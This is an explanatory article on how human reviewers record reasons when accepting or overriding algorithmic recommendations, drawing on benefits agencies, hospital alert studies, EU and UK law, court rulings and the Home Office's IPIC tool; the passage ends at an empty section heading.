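# Written justifications in human review of algorithmic decisions: how reviewers record their reasons and what the records show

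## What does a reviewer of algorithmic decisions do, and what gets written down?

In human review of algorithmic decisions, a reviewer looks at an automated system's recommendation and at the case, then decides whether to accept or override the recommendation. The recommendation may be a score, a flag, an alert or a proposed decision. Many organisations, some of them under a legal duty, also want the reviewer to record a reason. This written justification can be a single entry from a menu or a page of prose.

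Some of the systems apply fixed rules written by people, as many hospital alerts do. Others are statistical models, which estimate a probability from past cases, or language models, which produce text. Public benefits agencies are currently showing a lot of interest in such systems. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing a model that picks claims for review, while staff make every decision. In the United States, Blake, in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, names Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia among the states that have invested in AI to flag possible problems in food-assistance cases.

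### An invented case

In this invented example, a benefits office uses a statistical model fitted to several thousand past claims that investigators had checked. The model gives each new claim a score between 0 and 1. If the score is above 0.60, the software flags the claim and proposes that the office hold the payment and investigate. One claim scores 0.82, and the officer's screen shows three factors under the score.

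The officer opens the file. The claimant declared four weeks of earnings, while the employer's return covers five, which accounts for the gap between the two figures. The bank account that also appears on another claim belongs to the claimant's sister, who took her in after a separation, and a letter on file confirms it. The officer overrides the flag and releases the payment. The software will not close the case until she fills in the reason field, so she picks a code and types two lines. The file now holds these entries:

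| Entry | Line from the invented case |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | Score 0.82. Hold payment and investigate. |
| System explanation | Main factors: declared earnings below employer's figure; bank account shared with another claim; recent change of address. |
| Feature attribution | Earnings gap +0.31; shared account +0.22; change of address +0.14; all other inputs −0.05. |
| Coded reason | 07: Evidence on file explains discrepancy. |
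| Free-text reason | Employer's return covers 5 weeks, claimant declared 4. Payslips match. Account is her sister's, letter on file. |

A system explanation is a system's account of its own recommendation, given as a list or in prose. A feature attribution is a system explanation that gives a number for each input, showing how much that input raised or lowered the score. One common technique is SHAP. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), lists it among the tools for making opaque models easier to review. SHAP starts from the model's average score and divides the difference between that average and this claim's score among the inputs. If the average here is 0.20, then 0.20 + 0.31 + 0.22 + 0.14 − 0.05 gives 0.82. The attribution of +0.31 shows that the earnings gap raised the model's score a lot, but the officer still has to read the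 payslips to learn that the two earnings figures cover different periods.

A coded reason is chosen from a fixed list, so it is quick to enter and easy to count, while a free-text reason is in the reviewer's own words. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* reports both kinds from practicing doctors who saw an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. The doctors overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts, choosing one reason from a list each time. Most often, they chose an entry saying that they planned to recheck the blood pressure, review the chart or talk to the patient, which doesn't show what, if anything, they thought was wrong with the recommendation. In some of the 98 free-text comments, doctors did object to the recommendation, writing that the patient could not tolerate the drug or that the matter belonged to another physician.

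The nearest real counterpart to the invented office was in Amsterdam. According to *Researchworthiness*, the municipality's entry in its public register of algorithms, a statistical model called Smart Check labelled welfare applications as worth investigating or not and showed staff which data had led to the label. One employee checked whether the application deserved investigation, a second investigated and gave an opinion, and a third decided. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, adds that the model used 15 inputs and flagged any score above 0.56, and that the city chose a type of model that was explainable. Amsterdam shelved Smart Check in late 2023, after a pilot that mostly produced more investigations.

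Other offices show the reviewer much less. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* describes a statistical model that screens requests for early benefit payments in Britain. High-risk requests, mixed with requests from a control group, go to an employee who approves or declines them. The employee sees no score and does not know that a model made the referral, so nothing they write can paraphrase the model's factors.

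### Checking each case and watching the system

Nothing happens to a flagged claim in the invented office until the officer acts. The office could instead let the software hold payments by itself while a supervisor watched a dashboard and stepped in when something looked wrong. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the officer to a gate and the supervisor to a switch. No decision comes out without the gate. The process runs without anyone touching the switch, though the person standing at it can stop or redirect things. (The usual names are "human in the loop" and "human on the loop", which people use so loosely that Baum and Laux wrote their paper to sort them out.)

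A small change in the software can move someone from one role to the other. Suppose the office set the software to hold flagged payments automatically after 48 hours unless the officer objected. Her screen might look the same, but she would now have a veto over holds that no longer need her approval.

A reviewer who must sign off on every case can leave an entry for each one. A supervisor typically leaves an entry only when they intervene, so there may be no record for the thousands of cases that went through untouched. A later reader then cannot tell whether the supervisor decided to leave a claim alone or never looked at it.

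Reviewers can also monitor a system's output after it has been used. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), tutors periodically read logs of students' chats with an AI and gave structured feedback on its answers, but this came too late for students who had already read those answers. Offices with too many cases for full review often check a sample. The EDPS points out that a harmful decision may already have taken effect by the time it is reviewed, and that errors in the unsampled cases may never be found.

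Checking every decision can be ineffective when reviewers have little time. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave workshop participants from psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check a language model's grades for 82 student answers, which left under 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every grade anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline grades or on areas where they expected the model to be weak.

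One person can do both kinds of work. If the officer notices that five-week returns have triggered a dozen false flags and tells the systems team, she is also overseeing the model. Her report is a failure record, separate from the justification in any one file. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide oversight along similar lines, into real-time correction of single outputs, systemic work on how the model behaves over many cases, and compliance checks against rules and contracts. A person who clicks "approve" on every case without exercising judgement is, on Baum and Laux's account, a gate but provides no oversight.

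### Over-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting a wrong recommendation. The officer would over-rely if she held the payment without noticing the fifth week. The opposite mistake, rejecting a correct recommendation, is under-reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on the subject and argue that how often people agree with a system does not show whether they rely on it well. People should agree often with a system that is usually right.

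This makes override statistics hard to interpret. An external audit cited by the EDPS found that police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a Spanish algorithm for assessing the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. That figure doesn't show how many mistakes were made.

From 2014, Polish job centres used a rule-based scoring tool to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that counsellors changed only 0.58% of the profiles. To change one, a counsellor had to type a justification that the ministry could see, and the software warned that the system registers all changes. *Poland*, an article by AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision-making, reports that staff lacked time and feared repercussions from supervisors.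 So counsellors probably left many profiles unchanged for reasons that had little to do with whether the scores were right.

Measuring over-reliance properly requires a known right answer and, ideally, a comparison with people working unaided. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) had both. Participants checked default judgments, which courts enter when a defendant fails to respond, against a set of requirements. The researchers counted the cases in which people with an AI assistant followed its wrong recommendation while people without it got the answer right. Assisted reviewers caught most of the AI's mistakes. Over-reliance affected few cases on any one requirement but occurred across the requirements, and the gains from following correct advice outweighed the losses. These results are encouraging, but 20 of the 22 reliance experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed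 used novices, who lack a working reviewer's caseload and supervisor.

### Four jobs for one text box

An organisation that adds a reason field usually has several aims, one of which is to make the reviewer think. An officer who has to explain the earnings gap must first look at it, and that is how she finds the fifth week. The text hardly needs a reader for this purpose, so a sticky note reading "Gap = 5 wks??" would have been enough.

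The EDPS holds that organisations must explain an automated decision well enough for the person affected to understand, review and challenge it. If the officer had accepted the flag, a useful explanation would have been: "We have held your payment because your employer reported £180 more than you declared for March. If this is wrong, send us your payslips." The claimant could not respond in the same way to "Accepted, 0.82, factors 1–3 present", though that might satisfy an auditor who only wants evidence that somebody opened the file.

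The third purpose of a written reason is to protect the organisation. Gaube and colleagues' template for planning oversight has a line for recording the rationale "for accountability and audit purposes". But the safest text is often the least informative. "All evidence considered in line with guidance" could be written about any claim. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports a real example from two Saudi hospitals, where staff chose the menu entry "physician approved override" for 43.3% of the medication alerts they overrode. That entry shows who took responsibility but contains nothing about the patient or the drug. A record that protects the organisation also doesn't always protect the reviewer, since a signed reason under a bad decision makes blame easy to assign. The EDPS warns against using reviewers as scapegoats for faults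 in design or workload.

Developers would also like reasons that help them find faults in the model. "Employer return covers 5 weeks, model treats it as 4" is of little use in a letter to the claimant, but it tells an engineer enough to find the fault. Such notes do occur. Healthcare IT News' *How 'cranky comments' can help spot CDS alert errors* describes how a student researcher found five malfunctioning hospital alerts by chance while reading the free-text reasons that clinicians had typed when overriding them.

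Developers can also learn from the decision alone, without reading the reason. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment of the early-payments model, counts a referral as correct if the human decision maker then refused payment. If reviewers relied too heavily on the model, each payment they wrongly refused would count as a correct referral. This is a strong argument for hiding the model's score from them, as DWP does. The assessment found that the model referred some age groups and non-UK nationals more often without a matching rise in refusals, and DWP decided to retrain it. Counts like these can reveal that referrals are going wrong for a group. Finding out why would require looking at the cases, and good free-text reasons would be a sensible place to start.

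### Right decision, good reason, operative reason

In another version of the invented case, the claimant does have an undeclared second job. The officer, who has forty flags to clear before lunch, sees the score of 0.82, accepts the recommendation and copies the top factor, "Declared earnings below employer's figure," into the reason field. Investigators later find the second job.

The reviewer's decision was right, and the reason she recorded is a good one because it is true, is relevant under the benefit rules and supports holding the payment. But she did not base her decision on it. She would have held the payment on any claim that scored 0.82, and she took the sentence from the screen after deciding. The score was her operative reason, which means that it changed the decision and that she could have decided differently without it. A justification is faithful if it names the operative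 reasons. Hers is accurate but not faithful, because it leaves out the score.

The answers can also differ in other ways. An officer might release a payment because the payslips match, when the payslips are skilful forgeries. The officer acted on a good reason but made the wrong decision. Another officer might hold a payment because he thinks people who move house a lot are cheats, write exactly that, and happen to be right about this claimant. His justification faithfully records his reason, even though the reason is a bad one.

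An investigation can establish whether the decision was right, and a reader who has the file and knows the rules can judge whether the reason is good. Finding the operative reason would require changing something in the file and seeing whether the decision changes, for instance by giving the officer the same file with a score of 0.31. If she now releases the payment, the score mattered. But if the score and the earnings figure would each have been enough for her, removing only one changes nothing, and the test has to remove both to show that they counted. Offices can hardly experiment on live claims, so they ask the officer instead, but people can be mistaken about their own reasons.

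In Polish job centres, homelessness could decide an outcome without being recorded on the form. Counsellors had to choose each person's obstacles to finding work from 22 options, and homelessness was not among them. One counsellor told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that she ticked "too much competition" if she suspected that the real problem was the lack of an address. Counsellors also described making sure that a homeless person was placed in the third profile, which closed off most programmes, whatever the automated score. The researchers learned about this by interviewing the counsellors.

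## Who requires a record of human review, and what must it contain?

Polish job-centre counsellors had to type a justification whenever they changed a profile, but the general European rules on automated decisions rarely require one. These rules oblige organisations to keep technical logs or involve a competent person, and an organisation can usually do both without recording that person's reasons.

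In the invented benefits office, an event log might contain the entry "09:14 score 0.82 displayed; 09:15 flag overridden by user 331". The office could prove that a person was involved by producing the officer's name, her training certificate and the rule that lets her release payments. Her reason for overriding the flag appears only in the line about the employer's five-week return.

The main general rules are in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the United Kingdom's version of it, and the EU's AI Act of 2024. The AI Act's strictest duties cover systems it classes as high-risk.

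| Rule | Log of events? | Proof that a person was involved? | That person's reasons? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | No | Yes, if the organisation claims that a person decided | No | Applies |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | No | Yes, if the organisation claims that a person decided | No | Applies since February 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 12 | Yes | Only for remote biometric identification | No | Starts December 2027 or August 2028 |
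| AI Act, Article 14 | No | The design must let a person oversee and override | No | Starts December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Yes, for at least six months | The organisation must assign competent people | No | Starts December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | No | The organisation must explain the system's role | In part: main elements of the decision, on request | Applies, but its effect before December 2027 is unclear |

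National law can go further. Germany's Administrative Procedure Act requires an authority that issues a written decision to give the main factual and legal grounds that led to it, which comes close to requiring the reasons the authority actually acted on. But the same section lets authorities omit the grounds from decisions issued with automatic equipment if the circumstances of the case don't call for them.

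### A person with the power to change the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the outcome.

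The article doesn't apply if a member of staff really makes the decision, so organisations have a motive to put a person at the end of the process and call the decision human. Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities finalised in 2018, a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The guidelines also tell organisations to record in their impact assessments how far people are involved and at what stage. An impact assessment describes the process in general, so the benefits office could write one before its officer had reviewed any cases.

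The GDPR separately makes organisations responsible for demonstrating that they comply. A reason written in each case would be good evidence of meaningful review, but the regulation leaves the choice of evidence open, and an office might rely on training records, override rates or testimony instead. (In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of a wider revision of EU digital law.)

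The United Kingdom rewrote its own Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations there now have more freedom to automate significant decisions, although the tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. But they must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Under the Act, a decision counts as solely automated if there is no *meaningful* human involvement in taking it, and anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

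None of this obliges a British reviewer to write down a reason. The closest thing to such a requirement is in the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) guidance on AI and data protection, which predates the Act. The ICO describes analysis of how often, and why, reviewers accept or reject a system's output as a key part of monitoring risk. It also warns that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they really assessed its output. An organisation can hardly analyse why its reviewers agree unless it asks them, so the guidance gives it a practical incentive to include a reason field.

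### What courts have made of human involvement

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's claim that people had reviewed its decisions to deactivate the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud. Uber argued that its software only produced signals, and that a specialist team in Kraków had investigated the drivers before deciding. A lower court had accepted this argument in 2021, but the appeal court rejected it because Uber had not shown that the team's role was more than symbolic. The drivers had received standard messages, nobody had spoken to them before the decision, and Uber had told the court little about the investigators' qualifications.

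So a description of a review procedure was not enough. The judges did not prescribe any form of record, but notes made at the time, showing what the team had found out about each driver, would have been obvious evidence to produce.

On the same day, the court ruled on Ola, another ride-hailing company, whose drivers wanted to know how it used their data. The judges held that Ola's fraud probability score and earnings profile formed part of automated decisions about the drivers, and that the company had to explain the logic. The dispute concerned the scores' effect on drivers' work more than the quality of any human review.

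In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled on a case in which one company calculated a score and another made the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, had given a lender a score for a woman, and the lender then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, there would have been a gap in the woman's legal protection, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain it.

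In SCHUFA, the EU judges relied on the German referring court's finding that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. They did not examine what any loan officer had written. High agreement between staff and the score does not prove over-reliance, but after SCHUFA it can help to show that the score was the real decision. An organisation that wants to argue otherwise needs evidence of what its staff added.

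*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, concerned the explanation that a person can demand after an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not meet this requirement, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give it to the authority or court, which weighs the competing interests.

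Telling someone how different data would have changed the result is close to applying the test for an operative reason to the model instead of the officer. But the case involved no reviewer's reasoning that the Court could have ordered anyone to disclose. When a person does review the score, an explanation of the model covers only part of how the decision was made.

### The AI Act's logs and overseers

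The AI Act is more specific about records, but most of its duties on high-risk systems have not started. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems with uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include access to public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Legislators blamed the late arrival of technical standards and national supervisory bodies. Most of the standards are still missing. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated this October, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

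Systems already in use get more time to comply. Under the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act applies to a high-risk system that was on the market before the new dates only if its design later changes significantly. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make their systems comply. A benefits office that installs its scoring model in 2027 could therefore use it for about three years before these duties apply.

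Organisations must already take measures to support AI literacy among the people who operate their systems, but since the Omnibus they do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

Once the postponed articles apply, they will produce many records about machines. The logging rule, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically over its lifetime. The rule is more detailed for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12*, those logs must cover when the system ran, which database it searched, the input that produced a match and who verified the result. An investigator could learn from such a log who the verifier was, but not why the verifier judged that the two faces did or did not match.

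Article 14 is about how systems are designed. In the wording that activeMind.legal reproduces, overseers must be able to interpret the output, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The article does not require them to use these abilities, so an officer who never overrides an output breaks no rule in it.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of deployers, the organisations that use a system. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, report serious incidents and tell people that they are subject to its use. Police who use facial recognition to search for a suspect after the event must document each use in the police file, and may not base a decision that harms someone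 solely on the system's output. The article does not oblige reviewers to record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation.

Practical advice to companies has the same gap. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organisational chart does not prove oversight. It calls for a named reviewer with stated decision authority, a trigger for intervention, an escalation route and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. This is useful evidence that somebody could have intervened, but it would contain nothing about the reviewer's thinking in the thousands of cases where the system behaves normally.

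Article 86 comes closest to requiring reasons. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from most Annex III systems. A person can demand an explanation if such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken" (quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*).

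Suppose the benefits office holds a payment and the claimant invokes this right. The office could reasonably begin its explanation with "Our model flagged your claim, and an officer then compared your declared earnings with your employer's return." But someone who never met the officer could write that sentence from the file months later. The article creates a duty to explain on request, and a note made at the time of the decision is only one way to prepare for that. Without a note, the office would have to ask the officer, who has handled hundreds of claims, what she remembers of this one.

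It is also unclear whether anyone can use the right yet. *Enlightenment 4.0* (Sozialministerium, 2025), a consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry, gave 2 August 2026 as the starting date, and the Omnibus did not change it. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027. A deployer could argue that it has no high-risk systems until then. A claimant could answer that Annex III has already been enacted and that legislators postponed much else but not Article 86. The claimant's reading seems to fit the purpose of the right better, but a court may have to settle the question.

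### The Supervisor's list of mistaken assumptions

All these rules assume that a suitable person, in the right position, will catch the system's mistakes. The EDPS devoted much of its 2025 paper to the ways in which this goes wrong, while declining to interpret the law. Its list of mistaken assumptions covers the technology, the reviewer's own behaviour and the way the two interact, and includes these six:

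- Systems will operate in the conditions their designers expected. In 2016 a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky, and the crash was fatal.
- Systems will hand unusual cases to a person. Babylon Health's symptom checker, which was part of a British health service, failed to detect serious conditions such as heart attacks, according to a regulator's report in 2018.
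- Automation does not affect human judgement. In a 2023 experiment, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with an AI's suggestions beside them, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong.
- A decision is not automated if a person supervises it. Police in Durham, in England, had the final word on whether a suspect went to a rehabilitation programme, but often followed the risk category from a statistical model called HART.
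- Reviewers have the authority to decide. The advisory group for England's 2020 exam-grading algorithm had no power to alter how the regulator applied it. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted.
- People and machines do better together. Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX, with too little training and information, struggled to override flight software that pushed the nose down. Two fatal crashes followed.

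Written reasons would expose some of these problems much better than others. A reviewer without authority might write "Score looks wrong, not allowed to change it", and a manager would struggle to explain away a few dozen such notes. The radiologists' errors would be harder to detect, because a doctor swayed by a wrong suggestion will probably record what she now believes she sees in the image, and her note will look like an independent reading.

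The EDPS also proposes that where reviewers rely heavily on recommendations, the organisation should presume that the decision is automated and design its safeguards on that basis. This is close to the SCHUFA reasoning, though the EDPS offers it as good practice. For benefits offices, it would like the software to pass a claim to a person when, for instance, income records conflict with declared income. In the invented case, the officer would then have received the earnings gap as a question to resolve, whereas the flag presented it as a reason to hold the payment.

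### Green's objection

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that such rules can do harm. He collected 41 documents: 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents on American risk-assessment tools in criminal justice and child protection. The policies restrict solely automated decisions, require officials to have discretion, or require human input to be meaningful. Green compared the oversight these policies expect with research on how people use algorithms, and concluded that the vast majority of that research suggests people cannot reliably provide this oversight.

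Green's second criticism, which builds on the first, is that an oversight rule can make a bad system easier to adopt and shift blame down to the person with the least control over it. Suppose critics object that a scoring model makes too many errors to use on benefit claimants, and the agency answers that an officer always takes the final decision. This satisfies the law, and the model goes into use without anyone having to show that officers catch the errors. When a claimant is harmed, the agency and the vendor can point to the officer who clicked "accept". Green's examples include a law in Washington State that lets agencies base high-impact decisions on facial recognition if there is "meaningful human review".

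He proposes what he calls institutional oversight, rather than abolishing human review or banning algorithms. Before adopting an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to publish a written justification of why it is suitable, with evidence that the planned form of human review works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The agency could not use the system until the justification had passed public review and won approval. Amsterdam's pilot of Smart Check produced roughly the kind of evidence he has in mind.

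The empirical part of the argument has held up fairly well, with exceptions. The default-judgment experiment suggests that people can sometimes review decisions effectively when the task is a clear set of requirements. But the rules have not become much more precise about what reviewers must do. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, reviewed 122 studies of accountability for applications built on language models. They found that researchers often invoke human oversight without specifying who reviews, on what evidence, or with what authority to overrule, and that researchers had argued for most accountability mechanisms without measuring whether they work.

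One reply to Green is that a record at least lets people contest the review. A claimant wrongly flagged by an approved system needs to know what the officer relied on in her case, and the system's advance approval does little to help her. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisations' umbrella group, argues similarly that an explanation under Article 86 has to let people challenge the decision effectively. The Uber drivers' success also supports the reply. They won because the company had to substantiate its claim of human review and could not.

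This is a good argument for recording reasons, but a weaker defence of the present rules, which mostly require logs and the names of competent staff. It also depends on the claimant being able to see the record and dispute it. It doesn't answer Green's point about performance, because an officer can document a bad review as thoroughly as a good one. An agency could take both approaches, justifying its system before adopting it and recording reasons in each case.

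Another difficulty with relying on records in court is that a company in Uber's position could respond to defeat by giving its investigators a longer form to fill in. Judges in the next case would then have several paragraphs on each driver, but could not tell from those alone whether the investigators had spent any more time on the evidence.

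## How does the form shape what reviewers write?

The designer of a form decides which decisions need a reason, whether reviewers type it or pick it from a list, what the software fills in for them, and whether they can leave it blank. Some of the gaps and stock phrases in a record therefore result from the form's design. If a company lengthens its form after losing in court, its records will get longer, and the new questions will influence what they contain.

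### Reasons for rejections only

The British Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to select people for immigration enforcement. It applies fixed rules, with no machine learning, to data on nationality, health, criminal convictions, past detention and much else. Its recommendations include preparing someone's removal from the country, detaining them when they next report to the authorities, and sharing their details with a department that may then stop their benefits.

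The campaign group Privacy International obtained redacted training guides for IPIC after a year of freedom-of-information requests and a complaint to the ICO. Its *Automating the hostile environment* (October 2024) pointed out that officials had to explain rejecting the tool's recommendation but not accepting it. The group's *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025), a formal complaint about IPIC and a second tool, reconstructs the process in more detail.

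An official opens a recommendation and sees tabs on matters such as barriers to removal, family status and vulnerability. Most of the guides also tell officials to check the department's main case databases. The official then accepts the recommendation, rejects it or, under most sets of rules, puts it on hold. Accepting requires no explanation, but rejecting brings up a menu headed "why do you want to reject this case", and holding also brings up a menu. Under the rules for preparing removals, officials have 5 days to change an acceptance and 20 days to change a rejection, so they have longer to reconsider sparing a person than pursuing one.

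With this form, the officer in the invented benefits office would have had to explain why she released the payment, but she could have held it with one click.

The form asks officials for a reason only when they reject a recommendation. This is sensible given the stated purpose of the reasons, which the training guides say is "to assist in identifying issues in the business rules and/or data", since rejections are where such issues are likely to surface. But the people who face detention or removal are the ones whose recommendations officials accepted, so their entries contain no reason. IPIC keeps each recommendation for at least five years, and staff who look a person up can find what the tool recommended, whether an official accepted it and when. Jeremy Bloom, a solicitor at Duncan Lewis, a firm that searched its clients' Home Office files for mentions of IPIC, told Privacy International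 that officials sometimes accept recommendations without giving any reasons, though the form would lead even a careful official to leave such a record.

It is harder to establish whether the form also makes officials accept more of the tool's recommendations. Privacy International argues that the unequal requirements are "design nudges" that encourage rubber-stamping, particularly when the department is trying to clear a backlog. The complaint quotes the Home Office's evaluation of the IPIC pilot, which reported an "increased accepted rate" compared with earlier ways of working. But the rate may have risen because the tool picked more suitable cases, and comparing two whole systems can't isolate the effect of one menu.

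Both accepting and rejecting a recommendation create further work. Staff must enter an accepted recommendation in the core casework systems before it takes effect, and an official who rejects one must update those systems so that the tool does not recommend the same person again. Picking a reason from a menu adds little work by comparison. Having to give a reason may matter more because it signals to officials which answer they need to defend. The guide for sharing data with other departments tells managers to inform the team that runs the rules if "too many cases have been rejected".

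The Home Office replies that staff make the decisions. It told the Information Commissioner that staff are "encouraged to reject" a recommendation if the action is inappropriate, and that it sets no targets for acceptances or rejections. The Commissioner accepted this account in the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024). But the dispute was about whether the Home Office could withhold parts of its documents, so the notice did not settle whether the review satisfies data protection law.

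The August 2025 complaint to the regulator argues that officials' review of IPIC recommendations is not meaningful, and it cites the imbalance in the form as evidence. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reported that the regulator was looking into the claims. Privacy International's case page, *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, still showed no outcome in May 2026.

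Reviewers sometimes disagree with an algorithm even when the form makes disagreeing harder. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers who take reports of child abuse and neglect see a score from 1 to 20, which a statistical model calculates from county records. For the highest scores the default is an investigation, and workers need a supervisor's approval to close the report instead. This is a much bigger obstacle than a menu, yet supervisors regularly override the default. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines decisions made there after a technical fault caused the tool to display some wrong scores. Workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even where an override needed approval.

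One likely difference is that the hotline worker has information the model lacks, from hearing the caller describe the child's situation. IPIC officials mostly consult the department's own records, which also supply the tool's data. An official with no new information has little basis for disagreeing with a recommendation, whatever the form requires.

### Fields that reviewers can skip

Hospitals have collected override reasons on a far larger scale than immigration departments. *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) covers a year of data from ten American clinical sites whose software warned prescribers about drugs that interact badly. Clinicians overrode 91% of about 3.1 million alerts. Two sites required them to choose a reason for every override, and the other eight left it optional.

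| Site | Coded reasons on offer | Reason required? | Overrides with a coded reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 16 | Yes | 100% |
| 9 | 21 | Yes | 100% |
| 10 | 3 | No | 82% |
| 8 | 9 | No | 81% |
| 1 | 7 | No | 44% |
| 5 | 6 | No | 27% |
| 4 | 6 | No | 18% |
| 3 | 6 | No | 17% |
| 2 | 100 | No | 12% |
| 7 | 3 | No | 8% |

Site 2 listed 100 reasons and had a low completion rate, perhaps because the long list made people give up. But the two sites with only three options had completion rates of 82% and 8%, so something else about those workplaces or their software must have mattered a great deal.

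An optional field also makes totals hard to interpret. Across the eight optional sites, clinicians gave a reason for about 37% of overrides, and nobody knows how the other 63% differed. Perhaps clinicians explained the risky overrides and skipped the routine ones, or only answered when they had time. Site 6, which was large and required a reason, supplied about two thirds of all the reasons in the study. Wright and colleagues' finding that three categories cover 78% of overrides with a reason therefore reflects that site's menu and habits more than American prescribing.

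Reviewers who are required to give a reason don't always enter a meaningful one. Wright and colleagues cite earlier studies in which clinicians who had to type something often entered a space or random characters to get past the screen. Wright and colleagues also suspect that people who must choose from a list often pick the top item.

At the two Saudi hospitals, rule-based software asked for a reason whenever a doctor overrode a medication alert, but the menu of reasons included "No Overridden Reason Selected". In *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, that entry accounts for 37.7% of some 4.2 million overrides. That entry and the equally uninformative "physician approved override" make up four fifths of the records. The software then invited doctors to type an explanation, which they did for about one override in 300. Of what they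 typed, 68% was meaningless, such as "S", "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

The researchers recommend removing the "no reason" entry, but this seems unlikely to help much by itself. Doctors who now choose it would have to select another entry, and "physician approved override" would still be available. The record would look more complete without containing more information. It might even be slightly worse, because later readers who see "no reason" at least know that the doctor gave none.

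The number of alerts is probably the bigger problem. For inpatients, the software produced 323 alerts for every 100 medication orders, and few people would write a thoughtful reason three times per order. The decisions were better than the records. Two clinical pharmacists checked 307 of the overridden alerts against the patients' files and judged that doctors had been right to override 79% of them. But for alerts about newly recorded drug allergies, they approved of only 16 of 37 overrides. That is a small sample, but a readable reason would have been most useful for these alerts.

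Reviewers can avoid a compulsory question if another button lets them leave the screen. In the American trial of an alert about high blood pressure in kidney disease, doctors could not continue until they accepted the alert, gave a reason for overriding it, or clicked "remind me next visit", which required no justification. They deferred 182 of the 1,243 alerts (14.6%) this way, and deferred 18 of those again at the next visit. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* suggests that doctors either had more urgent things to deal with or had found a workaround. Both explanations seem plausible, and the trial also ran during the pandemic, when many patients were returning after a long gap in care.

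IPIC's designers largely prevented officials from deferring a case without explanation. An official who puts a case on hold must choose a reason, such as referring it to a manager, and the guide for removals warns against using the hold to manage cases over a long period. Officials can leave the screen without explaining anything only if they accept the recommendation.

### What a list leaves out

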